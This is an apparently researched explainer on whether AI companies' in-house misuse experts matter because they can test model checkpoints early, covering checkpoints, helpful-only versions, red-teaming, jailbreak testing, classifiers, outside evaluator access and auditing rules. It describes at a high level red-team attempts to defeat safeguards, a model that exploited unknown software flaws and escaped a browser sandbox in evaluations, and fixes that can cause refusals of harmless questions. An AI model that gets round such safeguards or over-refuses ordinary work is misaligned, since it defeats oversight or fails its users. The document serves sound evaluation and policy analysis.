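# Do In-House AI Misuse Experts Matter Because They Can Test Models Early?

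## Model checkpoints, misuse testing and the people who do it

Misuse testing checks whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by guiding them through the production of a pathogen or by finding a way into a company's network. Companies that build the most capable models do much of this testing before release. Some employ biologists, chemists and security specialists as misuse experts, and they also hire outside firms and give some access to independent evaluators and government institutes. One argument for employing misuse experts directly is that an employee can test a model while the company is still training it and report a problem while it is still easy to fix. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how companies make models, because "early" can refer to several points in the process, and what a company can still change differs at each.

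### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, is convenient to follow because its *System Card* (2026) gives dates for several steps leading to its release. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.

In the first stage, pretraining, Anthropic trained the model on filtered text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text piece by piece, and each wrong prediction leads to small adjustments in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. What the model learns about virology or network security is spread through those weights, so nobody can simply delete it afterward.

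The next stage is post-training, in which the company trains the same weights further until the text predictor behaves as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This outline still holds for newer models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary Anthropic published with its November 2026 models.

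The company saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), at various points in training. One saved before training ends is an intermediate checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so staff can load it and test it while training continues, and the company could in principle let outsiders do the same.

Companies also prepare a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The release candidate comes near the end and is the version the company plans to release unless the last tests reveal a reason not to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, reports that staff tested several checkpoints with safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidate. Some checkpoints did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear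 weapons, and others on tests of cyberattacks or autonomous work, so Anthropic took the highest score that any of them reached, which a tester with only one version cannot do.

Early signs during Mythos Preview's training pointed to very strong abilities. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, and on February 24, 2026 it opened an early version to wide internal use. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The biological tests with human participants, which were slower, used a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint.

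Other developers have reported much less testing during development. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers only evaluations that the company ran on a near-final release checkpoint. A company can test its own model early because it has access throughout development, but it still has to decide to do so.

### What a model can do, and whether its protections hold

Capability testing measures what a model can do for a person who means harm. Safeguard testing checks whether the protections around the model would stop that person from getting that help. These protections include refusal training, monitoring, access rules and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block dangerous ones. The two kinds of test require different versions of the model.

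Refusals make a capability test harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer a question about growing a virus may still know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its September 2026 model, took a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, which is what the most common expert answers would score. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, so the test doesn't show whether it reached the warning line. Testing a version that doesn't refuse narrows this range, and OpenAI used such a "helpful-only" version for several of its harder tests of biological design.

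But helpful-only versions also have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Some weaknesses testers saw, such as errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, may also be more pronounced in that version than in the released one.

Capability testing depends on people as well as automated question sets. In red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous help from a model or to defeat its safeguards), Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defense work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert has. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to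 a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Because experts in the same field can disagree this much, a single expert's rating is weak evidence. Companies also run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risk-related task with and without the model's help, and these take even longer than red-teaming.

Safeguard testing needs the protections switched on, in roughly the form users will encounter, and the results depend on which protections are included. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training, but without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the tests covered only one of several layers of protection. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received versions of Astra for both capability and safeguard testing. It tested capability with the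 classifiers off, using a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one. For safeguard testing, it received two configurations with safeguards.

In results from July 2026, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of being able to run a harmful influence campaign autonomously, and that the fully trained model refused to try. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained model, nobody could have told whether it had a dangerous ability that it was refusing to use.

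Capability testing can begin on an intermediate checkpoint, well before release. Testers can't finish safeguard testing until the final refusal training is done and the classifiers exist, so both staff and outsiders have to do some of it close to release.

### What can still change, and when

An early finding is useful only if someone can still act on it. The earliest remedy is to keep dangerous material out of training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributed that model's relative weakness at cyberattack and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. This choice has to be made early, because removing text that a model has already learned from means repeating all or much of the pretraining run, which is very expensive just before a launch. Refusal training is no substitute because it leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a helpful-only version of the model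 can still reveal it.

Testing during training can also inform decisions about whether and how to continue training a model, which can't be made once training is over. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview card that its risk assessment bears on these decisions.

Post-training is easier to revise. After testers find a weakness, a company can add refusal training and test again (a test-and-fix cycle). OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The company can therefore make some adjustments after release without new training.

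Classifiers are even more flexible because they are separate from the main model, so engineers can retrain them or move their thresholds at any time, including after release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. The company can start with strict classifiers and loosen them later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while staff work to make the classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

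Access rules can also change late. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). One round of capability testing can serve both products, but each set of safeguards needs separate testing. The decision to release comes last, and Anthropic changed its usual practice on that decision with Mythos Preview.

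How early a tester needs access to a model therefore depends on the remedy. A specialist who gets the model two weeks before launch may be early enough if the company usually responds to a dangerous finding with a stricter classifier, but is far too late if it usually responds by changing the training data.

### Who does the testing

At Anthropic, at least, staff do most of the misuse testing. The company ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. The Opus 4.6 card describes the process. The Bio and Cyber teams, and a third team that tracks AI's ability to do AI research, tested the model and summarized their findings in a report, which a separate internal team criticized. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, then decided with the chief executive which level of protection the model required. The staff experts' findings therefore pass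 through only a few steps before reaching people who can change the model or hold it back.

Contracted specialists supply knowledge that a company lacks or wants a second opinion on. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte (a consultancy) and Signature Science (a scientific contractor). The tasks test whether a model can design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Staff can run these tests on any checkpoint, so an outside specialist's knowledge can help test early versions of a model that the specialist can't access. Some contractors and partners also work with the models directly. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the filtering of biological content disabled. OpenAI brought in the security firm Irregular to test Astra's cyber abilities.

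Independent evaluators publish conclusions under their own names. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out long tasks, such as AI research, on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and similar behavior. Neither mainly studies weapons, so their dealings with companies are better evidence of the access outsiders can get than of a biologist's value. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and direct use of the model. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

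The remaining group is government institutes, mainly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI took part in biological red-teaming of Opus 4.6 and made its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Government organizations also tested Mythos Preview before its release, in areas including cyberattacks and weapons.

Some of these outsiders do get early versions. METR (2026) tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. This seems better than the usual terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little technical information and days rather than weeks. They also argued that companies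 could probably widen this access safely, with technical controls and with precautions that other industries already use. If they are right, early testing may not require a job at the company, and it is unclear whether early and repeated access is the main reason to employ misuse experts.

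## The view that staff experts matter because they can test early and often

The strongest version of this view rests on repeated testing as much as early testing. Suppose a biologist on a company's staff finds that a checkpoint gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. She can show the people training the model that afternoon and test their fix on the next checkpoint a week later. If the fix fails, they have time to try another. An outside biologist who gets the model two weeks before launch may find the same problem, but the company then has to choose between a hurried repair and a delay. Even if the two biologists are equally good, the company benefits from employing the first because she gets more chances to test fixes.

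### How companies explain the work

Companies imply this argument more often than they state it. Anthropic came closest in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which described testing the model throughout fine-tuning, the part of post-training that shapes how a model responds. Its "internal subject matter experts promptly shared findings with the finetuning team", which could then improve later versions. That statement covers nearly the whole argument, but only in very general terms. The tests covered bioweapons and cyberattacks along with child safety, bias and hate speech, so some of these experts may never have worked on weapons. Anthropic gave no example of a finding or a fix alongside the statement.

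Anthropic made a more commercial version of this argument in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a post about the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. It argued that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", because the team plans its tests in advance and the company commits beforehand to which results would call for stronger security. The company wanted to automate more of the work so it could test more often. The reasoning is plausible, since a company that learns of a dangerous ability during training can prepare protections without delaying the launch.

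"Early" can also mean when a danger is first emerging across models, rather than early in one model's training. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) treated the first faint signs of danger in the models of the time as a chance to study and reduce the risk. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025), a member of the team, wrote that its small groups on biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy try to predict when new abilities will emerge. Outside researchers can do much of this forecasting with models that are already public.

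Job advertisements are more specific about duties. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* gives the plainest account of testing during training. Its representative projects include monitoring that "caught capability jumps during model training" and a project that cut evaluation time from days to minutes. But the job was for engineers, who needed no expertise in any particular area of risk. They would build tools that let specialists write new tests quickly. A programmer may therefore be the first to notice a jump in a model's virology ability, using a test that a biologist may have written months earlier.

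Anthropic's job advertisements for biologists emphasize working closely with the people who build protections. *Biological Safety Research Scientist* lists duties that include evaluating new models, developing training data for safety systems, and making biological safety part of the whole development process. *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* describes a team that combines knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats with machine-learning engineering and builds both classifiers and tests. Anthropic also expects demonstrations of risk to help research on protections, according to *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*.

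OpenAI puts more weight on judgment. It asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats in its job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. The specialist works out how a determined attacker might use a model, turns findings into follow-up work for other teams, and manages a program that rewards outside researchers for useful findings. In another advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI stresses the scientific validity of the tests, so that leaders can trust the results at launch.

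OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* comes closer to the argument for early testing. The team measures abilities and works on protections, which the researcher would attack and then improve. Even so, OpenAI lists a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have", and it doesn't mention testing models during training in either this advertisement or the biosafety one. The omission is weak evidence against the view, because an employer has little reason to advertise access that it takes for granted.

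### From a new checkpoint to a fix

The test-and-fix cycle begins when the company saves a new checkpoint. Staff can load it the same day because it is already on the company's machines. An outsider has to wait for someone to approve sharing it and set up access.

Staff can also compare automated test results across checkpoints. If a model's score on a set of virology questions rises from 30% at one checkpoint to 45% at the next, staff can see the jump and ask what changed in training between the two. An outsider who receives only the later checkpoint sees a score of 45% and can't tell whether the ability is new. For Opus 4, Anthropic generally repeated every evaluation on each checkpoint, which makes such comparisons possible.

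Such tests can only detect what somebody thought to measure. Mowshowitz expects that some future model will suddenly become much better at helping with biological weapons, and he doubts that Anthropic's methods will catch this in advance. That is a reason for experts to explore checkpoints even when test scores haven't changed.

An expert then has to find out what a flagged score means. For example, OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also did well on the new test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a well-protected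 browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. These results made it clear that the perfect score reflected a real ability.

Biologists can't check their findings so directly and have to rely on judgment, because they won't make a pathogen to test a model's advice. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5.1 tended to give optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged, and that some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others kept them in their work. An expert's probing may therefore make a flagged result either more or less alarming. A staff expert can also ask a colleague for a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint, or for more computing time, and continue testing the next day.

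Being in-house probably saves the most time when the expert passes a finding to the engineers. A staff biologist can show them the full exchange with the model, including details too dangerous to send by ordinary email, and the engineers know what went into the latest round of training. An outsider has to write a report, agree on a safe way to deliver it, and answer questions from people who may not be free to explain how they trained the model. In teams like the one Anthropic advertises, where biologists help build the classifiers, there may be almost no hand-over.

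Finally, the expert tries the same requests on the next checkpoint to see whether the fix worked and whether the model has started refusing harmless questions from ordinary researchers. If the expert has moved on to another client by then, someone else has to learn the case from scratch.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report doing

Anthropic calls its practice "iterative model evaluations" and introduced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4. For Opus 4, staff tested the same range of versions as they later did for Opus 4.6. Where possible, they tested each version with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before it answers.

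The practice was still in place in September 2026, though it varied by type of test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated tests on novel biological weapons on the final version, while most participants in red-teaming and other human exercises used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. The system card contradicts this elsewhere by stating that all the catastrophic-risk evaluations used the final version. The more detailed account, with several checkpoints, is probably accurate. The company may also skip slow methods such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The practice probably continued with Mythos 5.2 in November, since Mowshowitz saw no real change in that part of the card.

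These cards are good evidence that Anthropic's staff test early and repeatedly, but weaker evidence that they then fix what they find. Anthropic says it tests to understand how dangerous abilities develop during training, and for Opus 4 the combined scores went to the company's leaders and oversight bodies, who don't retrain the model. The sentence about experts promptly sharing findings comes from a different part of the Opus 4 card, on whether the model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic also gives the number of checkpoints only as "multiple" and doesn't give the days between them, so outsiders can't work out how many complete cycles took place.

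OpenAI's closest comparable account describes how it prepared Astra. The company first judged that the model might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it had. Over several weeks, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model. Staff and outside red-teamers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI fixed weaknesses, and staff then began a new round of attacks. OpenAI describes more of the repair work than Anthropic does, but less about tests on a series of checkpoints. Its use of outside red-teamers also shows that people don't have to be employees to take part in the cycle.

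### How many cycles fit before release

Some simple arithmetic, with illustrative figures, shows how much extra time might be worth. The number of complete test-and-fix cycles is

cycles = (days available − setup days) ÷ days per cycle, rounded down.

Suppose staff need no setup and have 42 days with a model, the time between the start of wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. Outsiders have either 8 or 28 days, and need three days to get their accounts and tools working.

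| Tester | Days available | Setup days | Complete 5-day cycles | Complete 21-day cycles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 42 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Outsiders with a short window | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Outsiders with a longer window | 28 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

If each cycle takes 5 days, staff complete eight cycles and outsiders with the short window complete one. Those outsiders can report a problem and check one fix, but they have no time to check another if it fails. Outsiders with 28 days complete five cycles, which may well be enough.

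The length of the window matters much more than the setup time. Even with no setup, outsiders would complete only one cycle in 8 days and five in 28. If the company gave them the same 42 days as staff, they would complete seven cycles despite the three days of setup. So most of the staff's advantage in this example comes from when the company chooses to let outsiders in.

Slow hand-overs can take up more time than slow setup because they recur in every cycle. If sending a report and getting a new version back added two days to each cycle, outsiders with 28 days would complete three cycles instead of five. A longer window doesn't remove this part of the staff's advantage.

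Staff have less of an advantage when the testing method is slow. In an uplift trial, for example, the company might need 21 days to recruit participants, run the experiment, have experts grade the results and change the model. Staff have time for two of these cycles and outsiders with 28 days have time for one, so the staff's lead falls from three cycles to one. An 8-day window is too short for even one trial, however early in training it falls.

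This is a problem for the view that early access is the main reason to employ misuse experts. Test cycles are shortest when the tests are automated, and a company can run those without a biologist. They are longest for large human studies, where expertise matters more but being on staff allows few extra rounds of testing. The view is most convincing for informal probing, which is quick and needs an expert. For example, a staff expert might spend an afternoon testing a new checkpoint and talk to the engineers the next morning.

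The formula also assumes that every cycle is equally useful and that testing is the slowest step. The first cycle usually catches the most obvious problems, so eight cycles are probably much less than eight times as useful as one. And if the training team needs two weeks to produce each fix, staff can complete only three cycles in 42 days, however fast the biologist works.

### What has to be true for the view to hold

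More rounds of testing help only if early findings lead to changes. If the training team is too busy to act on them, later tests merely confirm the first. A late finding can still be useful for adjusting classifiers and for developing the next model. Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to design safeguards for later Claude models, and an outsider who tests only near release can contribute to that work.

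Early results also have to carry over to the released model. The uneven results of Opus 4.6's checkpoints showed that scores don't simply rise together during training. A weakness that an expert finds early may disappear without any fix, and a dangerous ability may appear after the last careful test. This makes repeated testing more valuable, because one early test soon goes out of date, but it also makes each early finding less reliable.

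The view also requires that outsiders can't get the same access, and Anthropic's own practice raises some doubt about that. In a small study of planning for a biological attack, Anthropic gave participants from an outside firm, Sepal AI, two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including a helpful-only version. Employees in the study used a different preview version or an older public model, so the outsiders had at least as wide a range of unreleased versions. Anthropic picked those versions for one exercise, which is much more limited access than being able to test each new checkpoint as it appears, but it could presumably share more versions with outsiders.

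## The view that outside experts could do the same with better access

Defenders of outside testing reply that staff experts are ahead only because companies give outsiders limited and late access. The earlier arithmetic supports them, since outsiders who had the model for as long as staff fell only one test-and-fix cycle behind. On this view, early access is valuable but is a poor reason to hire a biologist in-house.

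### What better access would include

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues divided access into three dimensions: the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, a tester can send a model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. It also lets the tester train the model further on her own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. White-box access gives her the whole model, including the numbers it computes while working on a request.

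Information covers the training data, the set-up in which people will use the model, the company's own test results, and the safeguards. A company can share only a yes-or-no assurance about its internal results, or it can hand over full reports and transcripts.

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

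Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the option to turn off classifiers | Topics left out of training, a list of safeguards, brief assurances about internal results | At least 20 business days |
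| AL2 | Further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities behind the model's answers | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals and direct access to classifiers | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significantly more capable models, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the outside experts' results. They think the leading companies could offer AL2 today.

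Intermediate checkpoints are in AL1, the lowest level. That seems right, since sending requests to a checkpoint reveals no more of its internals than sending them to the finished model. This placement also supports the case for outsiders, because the access that gives staff their head start is among the least sensitive kinds.

But the scheme covers how long testers have but not when they start. A company could give testers ten checkpoints four weeks before release and still meet AL1. An outside biologist could then work out when a dangerous ability appeared, but too late to influence the training that produced it.

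To match a staff biologist, an outside biologist would need each checkpoint soon after the company saved it, along with the internal test results that show what changed since the last one. Full reports of those results come only with AL3. Charnock and colleagues allow a company to mix levels in this way, choosing a different one for each dimension of access.

Deeper access can also make up for some lost time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice virology question 10% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times will typically be off by about three percentage points, but one who can see the model's probabilities can read the figure directly. This doesn't help much with a long plan for growing a virus, because an expert still has to read and judge it.

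### What the standards ask for

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues sometimes call the figure a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording. The passage covers staff teams, and a separate clause extends the same terms to outside evaluators.

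Twenty business days is four weeks, the same as the longer window in the earlier example, so it is enough time for several quick test-and-fix cycles but only one uplift trial.

Signatories must use outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as an older one, or safer. To use this exception, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on short benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and have no other reason to think it is riskier. The company makes this comparison itself. If its benchmarks miss a new biological ability, outsiders may never get the chance to find it.

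The second exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception will be hard to police until it is clear who counts as qualified. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work, among other options, while OpenAI's advertisement for a biosafety specialist asked for eight years. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on the question, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

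The Code's list of what evaluators may need includes helpful-only versions but doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues infer that companies probably have to provide them, because another part of the Code gives outsiders access to versions with the fewest safeguards after release. This inference is weak, because a version with few safeguards can still be fully trained.

Outside evaluators have also written a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for independent testing. One condition, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which leaves a lot to judgment. SecureBio, a Forum member that helped write the standard, applies it by requesting versions without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio doesn't set a minimum number of days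 for access, but it publishes which versions it received and for how long, and states in its public report if the access was inadequate.

SecureBio also wants pre-release versions "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", which makes sense for an evaluator whose job is to tell the public how dangerous a product is. But even if companies gave SecureBio everything it asks for, only their own staff would be testing early enough to affect training.

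### Working inside the company without joining its staff

A more ambitious proposal, the embedded assessment, would remove most of the practical differences between staff and outside testers. Independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the company give them a specific reason if it turns down a request for more information.

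They also recommend that the assessments run continuously, so that evaluators can follow changes, look into new concerns and check whether fixes still work. The company and the evaluators would agree in advance on access, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluators' independence and legal protections, so contract talks wouldn't use up testing time. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from it but couldn't cut findings just because they were unfavorable.

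An outside biologist embedded at the company would have as much time with the model as a staff biologist and could pass findings to the engineers just as quickly. The remaining differences would be who employs her and who controls what she publishes.

The first two pilots were much smaller than this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on an assessment at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked on site at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model they were investigating, which would make a misuse expert's job almost impossible.

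Both pilots concerned how models behave inside the companies that build them, so they are weak evidence about biological or cyber misuse. They show that a company can host outside evaluators, but they didn't test whether an embedded biologist would catch a dangerous ability early. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also focus on companies' internal use of AI. They recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use. They favor adding other areas later.

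The case for working on site is also weaker for misuse testing than for evaluating a company's internal monitoring. An evaluator can hardly judge monitoring without seeing it in operation, but a biologist testing a model for misuse can do much of her work remotely, with a checkpoint and a secure connection. Handing over her findings would take longer than if she worked on site.

Since the pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and he has promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. How much these promises help with misuse testing will depend on whether the evaluators include biologists and security specialists and can use models still in training.

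### Rules that could force companies to give more access

Only some of the rules that might widen access are binding. One binding rule is Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

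One of those requirements is to publish a description of how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can check whether the company follows the law and its own published approach, which is different from testing the model. A company whose approach gives outside biologists one week with the model just before release could probably still pass the audit.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign the Code because regulators will presume that those following it comply with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way.

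The European Commission has proposed much stronger access for its own evaluations. Its draft regulation of March 2026 would entitle it to "all levels of access granted to a provider's own employees", along with the model's weights. Uuk (2026) describes the proposal in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The draft doesn't set a length for these evaluations. Uuk asked the Commission to allow more time for riskier models and to make clear that its powers cover versions without safeguards.

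The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is only a discussion draft in Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

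### Why independence matters

Some people favor outside experts even if staff can test earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a mixed record in other industries. A staff biologist's employer makes money from releasing the model and usually decides whether to publish what she finds. She may be honest, but the public can't easily check.

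Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, and they propose four levels of assurance based largely on how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the top two aren't feasible yet. Outsiders would therefore need much more than early checkpoints to give the public strong assurance.

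An outside evaluator can also keep its tests secret from the company. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, the answers may have leaked into its training. A staff expert could also hide tasks from the training team, but people outside the company would have to trust that the tasks stayed hidden.

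Outside experts can be less independent when the companies they assess pay them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no funding for other assessments, and never accepts money that depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Working closely with a company can also make outside experts less independent. An embedded biologist who suggests a fix and then tests it is partly judging her own work, and she may be hoping for a job at the company. Uuk proposes making the Commission's evaluators wait a year before working for a developer. A company could also ask one outside team to help with fixes and another to judge the final model, but that would take more experts.

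### How companies reply

The industry's main answer to this view is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers. The report accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialist knowledge, but treats their work as an addition to internal testing, never a replacement. It says assessors should get only the minimum information they need, which would give them far less access than staff have.

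One objection to giving outsiders more access is that they could learn or spread company secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them. The objection is weaker when outsiders can only send requests to a checkpoint, although with early access they would still learn what the company is about to release. Staff can also take secrets to a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that an evaluator whose contract temporarily bars them from joining a rival may in some respects be less of a risk than an employee.

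Companies may also worry that an evaluator's written findings could be used against them in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report on what had happened. A company that volunteers for close inspection takes on this risk while a competitor that refuses avoids it, which is a good argument for making the rules apply to everyone.

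Outside testing also takes staff time. The company has to vet the evaluators, set up their devices and answer their questions, though it does much of this for any new employee. The burden may be heavier for the evaluators' own organizations, because few can do this work. If they send their best people to work inside companies, they may have to cut back on testing other models before release.

Release schedules are a harder problem. Longer access can delay a launch, and Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during the 20 business days before release that outsiders test something different from the final product. But the delay comes mostly from starting late. Outsiders who begin during training can do much of their work before the model is ready to launch, and if they have access to later checkpoints, they can repeat their tests as the model changes.

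The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended outside testing most valuable on models that are close to release or already public, because problems in a development version may not reflect what the released model can do. But it does want outsiders to review the design of a company's tests early, while staff can still improve them, which a biologist could do without access to the development version.

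Industry groups made similar objections while the EU was drafting its Code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the second draft revived mandatory outside assessment, which lawmakers had already rejected. A position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and favored methods that work after release, such as outside research and rewards for reporting flaws. Those methods come too late to change how the company trained the model. The final Code promises "adequate" access rather than "non-restrictive" access.

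The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people understand both dangerous biology and how to get the most out of a model. This shortage makes it difficult for outside organizations to find staff and for every company to hire its own experts. The Forum also notes that with outside specialists, companies don't need to keep large permanent teams for every kind of risk. That argument is more persuasive for a subject such as nuclear weapons, where some of the necessary knowledge is classified, than for biology or cybersecurity, where a company may want an expert's opinion on every new checkpoint.

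## The view that staff experts matter for other reasons

Early access to models may not be the main reason to employ biologists if a company would still have good reasons to employ them after giving outside biologists the same access as its staff. This view has no well-known advocate. It is an interpretation of what companies, mostly Anthropic, publish about their experts' work, and other companies may organize that work differently.

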